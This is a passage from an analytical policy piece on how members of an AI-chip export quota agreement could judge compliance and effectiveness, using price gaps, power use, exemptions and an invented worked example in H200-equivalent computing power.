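| Delays in punishing known breaches | Members leave undisputed breaches uncorrected | A careful investigation, or an offender that is already making up the excess |

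Suppose a server with eight H200s costs $400,000 in open markets and $900,000 in the restricted country. If the $500,000 gap lasts, smugglers evidently aren't bringing in enough servers to meet demand. If it shrinks to $100,000, members should check how much computing power the country is using. If use is rising as the price falls, supply has probably grown, but if use is falling too, demand has probably weakened. The buyer's own government can also keep the gap wide by holding up imports, as Beijing did in 2026, so a wide gap doesn't prove that the quota is responsible.

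The outsiders' share of sales can mislead because it rises when members sell less. If members cut their sales from 900,000 chips to 600,000 and outsiders keep selling 100,000, the outsiders' share rises from 10% to 14%. Members should therefore compare outsiders' output with a forecast made before the quota began. Even then, output above the forecast may not be a response to the quota, because a government may have paid for new factories for its own reasons.

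Electricity use is a rough check on whether chips exported to intermediary countries have been diverted. An H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If a country imports that many and its new AI data centres draw only 70 megawatts, about half the chips are idle, in storage or somewhere else. Stored chips should be running a year later, so if power use has not risen by then, diversion is more likely.

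Exemptions are easier to judge by the quantity of chips they cover than by how many are granted. A hundred exemptions that together add 2% to a quota matter less than one that adds 50%. Fewer requests could be a bad sign if members have started to ship without asking. CoCom members routinely approved one another's exemption requests, yet the embargo on the most sensitive goods lasted for decades, so frequent approvals alone do not show that an agreement has failed.

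Slow punishment is also an ambiguous sign. American sugar refiners who colluded in the 1920s and 1930s often ignored breaches or simply matched them, and their cartel survived. It matters more whether the breach stops and whether the offender gives something back. The members could agree on deadlines in advance, such as 90 days to settle the facts and another 90 to correct the excess. Without them, each government can say its investigation is still under way.

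No single sign would settle whether an agreement is holding. Suppose an agreement has a 17% chance of failing in a given year (Harrington and Wei's figure, used here for illustration), and a sign appears in 80% of failing years but also in 40% of sound ones. Seeing the sign raises the estimated chance of failure to 29%. A second, independent sign of the same quality raises it to 45%. But a boom in AI could increase outsiders' output, data-centre construction in intermediary countries and requests for exemptions all at once, and the three signs together would then be little better evidence of failure than one.

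### Compliance and effectiveness

A member complies if it ships no more than its quota. The agreement is effective if the buyer ends up with less computing power than it would have had otherwise. Compliance and effectiveness can differ widely, as the following invented example shows.

Before the agreement, the members sell a country 400,000 H200s a year. They then agree to sell it no more than 200,000 chips a year of any kind. Three years later they are still selling it exactly 200,000 a year, but the chips are now B200s, each 2.3 times as powerful as an H200. The table gives the computing power that the country's companies gain in a year, in thousands of H200 equivalents. The last column is an estimate of what they would have gained without the agreement.

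| Source | Before the agreement | Third year, with quota | Third year, without quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' chips | 400 | 460 | 1,380 |
| Outside suppliers' chips | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Extra capacity rented abroad | 50 | 250 | 100 |
| Total | 650 | 1,210 | 1,880 |

Every member has complied, yet the country gains 86% more computing power in the third year than it did before the agreement. Outside suppliers account for 300 of the increase of 560, rented capacity for 200, and better chips from the members for 60.

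The agreement has still had a large effect, because the country gains 36% less than it would have without the quota. Members reduced their sales by 920, of which outsiders replaced 100, so leakage is 11%. Rented capacity made up for another 150. A government could call this a success if it wanted to slow the country down, but would have to call it a failure if it wanted to hold the yearly gain at 650.

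Tightening the quota alone could not meet the stricter goal of 650. If the members had set their limit in computing power, at 200, the total would have been 950. A complete ban on their sales would have left 750, even if outsiders and rental companies had not responded by supplying more. To reach 650, the members would also have had to restrict rented computing or persuade outside suppliers to join.

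The judgment depends heavily on the last column, which nobody can observe. If the country's own government would have admitted only 200,000 of the members' chips anyway, the quota's effect was zero rather than a 36% reduction. Members should therefore write down their forecast, with a range, before the quota starts. Otherwise each government can later choose the comparison that suits its policy.

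Breaches can also get more attention than they deserve. If one member secretly shipped 20,000 extra B200s, members' total sales would exceed the quota by 10%, but the country's gain would rise by only 46, or about 4%. Renting abroad, which breaks no rule in this example, adds more than five times as much. The breach could still do more harm than renting if other members responded by abandoning their own quotas.
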